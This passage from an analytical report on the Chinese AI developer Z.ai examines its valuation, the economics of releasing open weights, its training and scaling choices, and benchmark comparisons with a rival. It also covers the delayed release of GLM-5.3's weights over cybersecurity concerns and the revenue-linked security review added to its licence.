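| August 2026 × 12 (US$1.6 billion) | 106 | 44 |
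| KGI's forecast for 2030 (RMB 28.7 billion) | 40 | 17 |

Anthropic was valued at 20.5 times its annualised revenue and OpenAI at 34 times, according to KGI. At its peak, Z.ai was valued at a higher multiple than either, even when measured against its forecast revenue four years ahead. It was also worth about 400 times the profit KGI forecasts for it in 2030. The growth Goldman predicts could justify that price only if Z.ai took a very large share of the market or became far more profitable than KGI expects.

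By 11 September the ratio of market value to annualised August revenue had fallen to 29, between the ratios of the two American companies. Investors no longer had to expect extraordinary growth to justify the price, but they did have to expect revenue to hold at August's level. Customers can switch models easily, and one strong month is a weak basis for estimating a year's revenue.

### Earning money from free weights

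Goldman points out that Alibaba's cloud service can offer GLM-5.2 without paying Z.ai. Z.ai therefore depends on its own cloud service and, less and less, on installations for customers. Its main advantage over other hosts is that its service gets new models first, as it did with GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3.

Outside hosts still limit what Z.ai can charge. At a gross margin of 24.6%, about RMB 75 of every RMB 100 in API revenue pays for running the service. A host with the same running costs could charge RMB 80 and make a profit, because it has no models to develop. If Z.ai matched that price, it would have RMB 5 left for research instead of RMB 25. To charge more than the other hosts, it has to run its models more cheaply, offer a better service or keep releasing new models before the old ones are available cheaply from other hosts.

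Z.ai argues that releasing open weights benefits it indirectly, because wide distribution brings feedback from real tasks. This is only partly convincing, since Z.ai normally receives neither a fee nor a record of what went wrong when someone runs the model on Alibaba's servers. The main benefit is probably that free weights make the model known and bring some users to Z.ai's paid service.

Goldman sees the lost income as a sign that Z.ai's revenue understates its potential, since people use GLM-5.2 several times as much as one would infer from its sales. KGI lists it under risks, as "revenue leakage". For Goldman to be right, Z.ai must find a way to charge other hosts. The bank expects more Chinese developers to adopt licences like MiniMax's, which require commercial users to agree terms with the developer. Z.ai could adopt such a licence only for a future model, because it has already released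 GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence.

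## Z.ai's own aims and how far its openness goes

Z.ai's long-term goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. The Beijing Municipal Government calls the company the world's first listed company centred on foundation models for AGI. Z.ai writes on the page *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5* that scaling "is still one of the most important ways" to make progress on AGI. The page doesn't define AGI or give a test for reaching it, so the tasks Z.ai trains its models on are a better guide to its plans.

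### Programming as the way to everything else

Z.ai put programming first because it expects the skill to carry over to other work. When it launched GLM-5.4 on 23 November, it called the model the start of "泛Coding", or generalised coding. According to *智谱发布GLM-5.4，瞄准泛AI编程领域* (罗亦丹 [Luo Yidan], 2026), it reasoned that code is becoming the basis for a much wider range of tasks. An agent that can write and run programs can also check a budget or reorganise a database. Programming also suits reinforcement learning, because software can test much of the result automatically.

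Z.ai's interest in long tasks has a similar basis. It warned that GLM-5.4 can easily think for a very long time, but found that the model's answers kept improving as it reviewed and corrected itself. Z.ai said it had always wanted this ability for long tasks. Customers may like it less, because they pay for the thinking tokens or use up their allowance on them.

Some of the training resembles the work of Z.ai's own engineers. In one GLM-5.3 task, the model worked in a machine-learning engineer's environment, where it had to find out why a training pipeline had slowed down, speed it up, and prove that the output was no worse. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports that Z.ai needed more practice environments than its developers could build, so it had agents build some.

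GLM-5.3's results fit the idea that these skills spread, but don't prove it. On GDPval-AA v2, the test of office work, Z.ai's model card for GLM-5.3 lists it at 1769 Elo points and GLM-5.2 at 1508, so judges should prefer the newer model's work about 82% of the time. But Z.ai had also made the training environments more varied, and some of the gain may come from direct practice at office work. Factual knowledge is still a weakness. GLM-5.3 answered 34% of the AA-Omniscience questions correctly, a much smaller share than other top models did.

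### Scaling with and without more parameters

The Beijing government is only partly right to praise Z.ai for avoiding "brute-force scaling", meaning progress through huge amounts of computing power. Z.ai doubled the number of parameters between GLM-4.5 and GLM-5, then kept the size fixed and scaled other things. Its announcement of GLM-5.3, as quoted by Interconnects, opened with "Scaling post-training is all we did".

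With GLM-5.4, Z.ai increased the depth of the network without adding layers. The model is a "loop transformer", in which a group of layers runs several times for each token and each pass refines the previous result. For example, if a model with 78 layers ran 40 of them three times, each token would go through 158 layer steps instead of 78. This would take about twice the computation per token but no extra memory for parameters. Willison (2026), in *GLM-5.4*, mentions another recent loop transformer, Inkling 2 Mini from Thinking Machines Lab, which runs its middle layers three times.

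Z.ai says that GLM-5.4 performs like a model with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. It has just over 700 billion, according to 快科技's *憋了近百天 3万亿参数国产AI巨兽还没到* (2026). Developers who pay by the token got access on 2 December at the previous model's price (IT之家's *GLM-5.4 API 上线智谱开放平台，价格与上代模型一致* (2026)). If the loops do add a lot of computation, Z.ai must either have saved money elsewhere or accepted a lower margin.

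Z.ai hasn't given up on larger models either. A member of its operations team said it had spent the past three months scaling both model size and the loop design, according to TechNode's *Zhipu rolls out GLM-5.4 with vision and million-token context* (2026). In late November, management still expected to release the 3-trillion-parameter GLM-5.5 in December (吕倩 [Lü Qian], *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出*, 2026). GLM-5.5 would be four times the size of GLM-5.2 and much closer to the brute force that Beijing said Z.ai had avoided.

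### Tang's forecast and Musk's

Tang Jie predicted that Chinese companies would match Claude Fable 5 in 2026, according to 快科技's *国产最大最强大模型GLM-5.5有望月底发布* (2026). He was replying to Elon Musk, who owns a rival AI developer and thought they would not do so until 2027.

This was ambitious but plausible. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, so a Chinese developer with the same six-month lag would match it in early December.

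GLM-5.3 came close much sooner. The table compares the two models on eight tests from Z.ai's model card. As on the Intelligence Index, Fable 5's results include some answers from Opus 4.8.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPval-AA v2 (office work, Elo) | 1769 | 1743 |
| AutomationBench (office workflows) | 48.2 | 46.2 |
| Agents' Last Exam (professional tasks) | 28.5 | 23.8 |
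| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.2 | 88.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools | 62.5 | 63.9 |
| Toolathlon Verified (use of tools) | 73.0 | 74.7 |
| DeepSWE (software engineering) | 66.9 | 69.7 |
| FrontierSWE (long technical projects, dominance) | 78.1 | 88.2 |

Most of the differences are small. GLM-5.3's 26-point lead on GDPval-AA, for instance, means judges should prefer its work in 54% of comparisons. Fable 5's clearest lead is on FrontierSWE, which has the longest projects in the table. Fable 5 was also far better at turning software flaws into working attacks. On Z.ai's private coding test, GLM-5.3 completed 34.5% of the tasks and Fable 5 39.5%.

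By August, Tang was therefore right in the sense that GLM-5.3 scored about as well as Fable 5 on many agent tests, but it didn't do as well on the hardest and longest work. 快科技 did not expect GLM-5.4 to overtake the leading American models, and hoped only that GLM-5.5 would match them in some uses. Anthropic has released newer Fable models since Fable 5, so even fully matching it would no longer put a Chinese model at the frontier.

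Leaked notes from a conversation with an unnamed Z.ai expert predicted that the company's next model would reach Fable's level. The notes are poor support for Tang's forecast because they also predicted that GLM-5.5 would come out in late October or early November, and it didn't.

### The argument for openness

Tang's post of 13 June implied that nobody should be able to withdraw the best AI at will. Z.ai put this into practice by releasing GLM-5.2 under a licence that doesn't let the company take the model back.

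In August, Z.ai extended the argument to security in a post quoted by Axios. It wrote that attackers already have open software to study, so the world "must also have an open shield". Z.ai said its models had found more than 2,400 software flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, and that over 1,000 of the flaws were of high or critical severity. It also invited maintainers of open-source projects to have a GLM model scan their code.

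The scans are useful, but Z.ai could run them without publishing any weights. The company also conceded that it can't control what anyone does with the model once the weights are public.

Openness has also helped Z.ai's business. It gets the models into foreign companies that would never send their code to Z.ai, and it attracts attention. Z.ai first offered GLM-5.3-Flash anonymously and free of charge as "Ox Alpha". Users spent days guessing who had made it, and some credited xAI or Google. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#24)*, describe the anonymous release as a way to build hype and to weaken the usual accusation that a developer has tuned its model to the benchmarks.

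A company can believe in openness and also profit from it. The two motives conflict only when openness becomes dangerous or expensive, and with GLM-5.3 there was a risk that it would become both.

### The delay and the new licence

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August but held back the weights. Li Zixuan, a senior manager at Z.ai, explained that the model's advanced cybersecurity abilities required an additional safety evaluation, according to IT之家's *智谱开源GLM-5.3模型权重，主打智能体编程与网络防御* (2026). Z.ai announced the release of the weights on the evening of 28 August, but the Italian IT company noze dates the upload to 25 August in *GLM-5.3: the weights, the licence and the benchmark method*. Both dates can be right if Z.ai uploaded the files before announcing them.

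The weights came with a new licence. It follows the MIT text almost word for word and still allows users to run, alter, retrain and sell the model. But it adds one condition, which applies to a company if both of the following are true:

1. The company or one of its affiliates runs a "Model as a Service" business, which gives outsiders access to a model or to its fine-tuning and leaves them meaningful control over the inputs, parameters or training data.
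2. The company and its affiliates together have revenue of more than US$10 billion in any 12 consecutive months.

Such a company "must pass Z.AI's security review" before it uses GLM-5.3, or any model derived from it, commercially. Z.ai decides what the review covers and how to carry it out, though the licence requires it to do so reasonably. Noze notes exceptions for products that build the model into specific features and for services that only pass requests to another host.

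For nearly everyone else, the licence works like the MIT licence. A bank can use the model in its own software, and a small host can sell access to it without asking permission. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Alibaba can't do this, because they all run large cloud businesses that sell access to models.

As written, the condition covers any commercial use of GLM-5.3 by a large company that already offers outsiders a model service, whichever model it runs. Amazon would therefore need approval even to use GLM-5.3 for its own programming. Li described the condition more narrowly, saying that a large company needs the review only if it plans to offer GLM-5.3 itself as such a service. Brand and Lambert also found that the English text doesn't define "affiliates", while the Chinese text uses a term defined in Chinese law. A small host with a very large shareholder might therefore not know whether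 the condition applies to it.

The condition also means that GLM-5.3 does not meet the Open Source Initiative's widely used definition of open source, as noze explains, because some users need Z.ai's permission. It is still an open-weight model.

### Safety, money or regulation

The delay looks like a real safety measure. Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws, but its skill at exploiting them grew faster than the company intended, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The delay also benefited Z.ai commercially, since no other host could run its own copy for those two weeks.

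Safety explains the licence much less well, because the review depends on a company's revenue and not on what its customers do. A small host with no monitoring needs no review, and neither does a criminal with a rented server. One could argue for checking the largest clouds first because they reach the most customers, but they probably already have some of the best security teams.

The commercial explanation fits the licence condition almost exactly, because the new licence gave Z.ai some control over the hosts that could pay the most. Goldman Sachs had expected licences of this general kind in July.

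Less than six weeks after the release of the weights, Amazon's cloud division began offering GLM-5.3 on its Bedrock service and agreed to share the revenue with Z.ai. 吕倩 (Lü Qian, 2026), in *智谱股价涨超5%，AWS Bedrock接入GLM-5.3并按调用量分成*, reports that Z.ai was working on similar deals with other foreign cloud providers and already had one with Alibaba. An AI-generated article, 金融界's *智谱GLM-5.3接入亚马逊云科技Bedrock，智谱与多家云厂商达成收入分成安排* (2026), adds that Goldman raised its forecast of Z.ai's annualised revenue at the end of 2026 from US$2.7 billion to US$3.2 billion, partly because of new terms with large cloud providers.

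These deals could be very profitable for Z.ai. If Amazon pays for the computing, a 25% share of the resulting sales would match the gross margin on Z.ai's own API in the first half of the year, and Z.ai wouldn't need any extra chips. Z.ai hasn't published its actual share.

Neither the licence condition nor Li's explanation mentions payment, and it isn't publicly known whether Z.ai has ever linked the review to a revenue deal. Amazon may also have had other reasons to pay, such as earlier access to new models. The best evidence that the review doesn't depend on payment would be a case where a large cloud provider passed it but refused to share its revenue.

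There is little evidence that Z.ai was responding to regulation. No known American rule required the delay or the licence, though Z.ai may have wanted to show restraint, as Axios reported in August that the Trump administration appeared to be considering ways to regulate open models. Beijing's city government wasn't applying public pressure either. On 30 July it was still praising GLM-5.2's availability for commercial use "without geographic restrictions". National regulators may have taken a different view in private. Competitors' criticism can't explain the delay either. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open-weight models with strong hacking skills on 17 August, three days after Z.ai had announced the delay.

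Z.ai most likely delayed releasing the weights for safety reasons and changed the licence to make money. The name "security review" makes the two decisions look more connected than they probably were.

### What the later releases show

Z.ai had also used the MIT licence for its earlier models, according to Brand and Lambert, so GLM-5.2's terms were not a special response to the order against Anthropic. Many Chinese developers had adopted permissive licences in 2025 after DeepSeek moved to the MIT licence with R1. But in 2026, the makers of the strongest Chinese models became more restrictive. Moonshot requires commercial agreements from companies that host or fine-tune Kimi K3 for others, and MiniMax requires them above a revenue threshold and bans certain uses. Over the same period, Google and Meta moved to the permissive Apache 2.0 licence.

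| Z.ai model | First available | Weights released | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 13 June, to subscribers | 16 June | MIT |
| GLM-5.3 | 14 August, to subscribers | 25–28 August | MIT text plus a review for the largest hosts |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | As the anonymous Ox Alpha | August | MIT |
| GLM-5.4 | 23 November, to subscribers | Planned, with no date given | Not announced |

Z.ai still publishes its weights, but no longer releases its best models on the terms it offered in June. The MIT licence now covers the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash, which has 321 billion parameters. By 2 September people had downloaded Flash 441,000 times, compared with 94,000 for GLM-5.3. Flash's size probably explains much of that difference, since it needs less than half the memory.

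GLM-5.4 is a harder test of Tang's principle. Z.ai opened it to subscribers first. Nine days later, after a safety assessment, it opened the model to developers who pay by the token. GLM-5.4 is in effect a closed model until Z.ai releases the weights, which it promised to do "responsibly after completing necessary safety hardening" but apparently had not done by early December.
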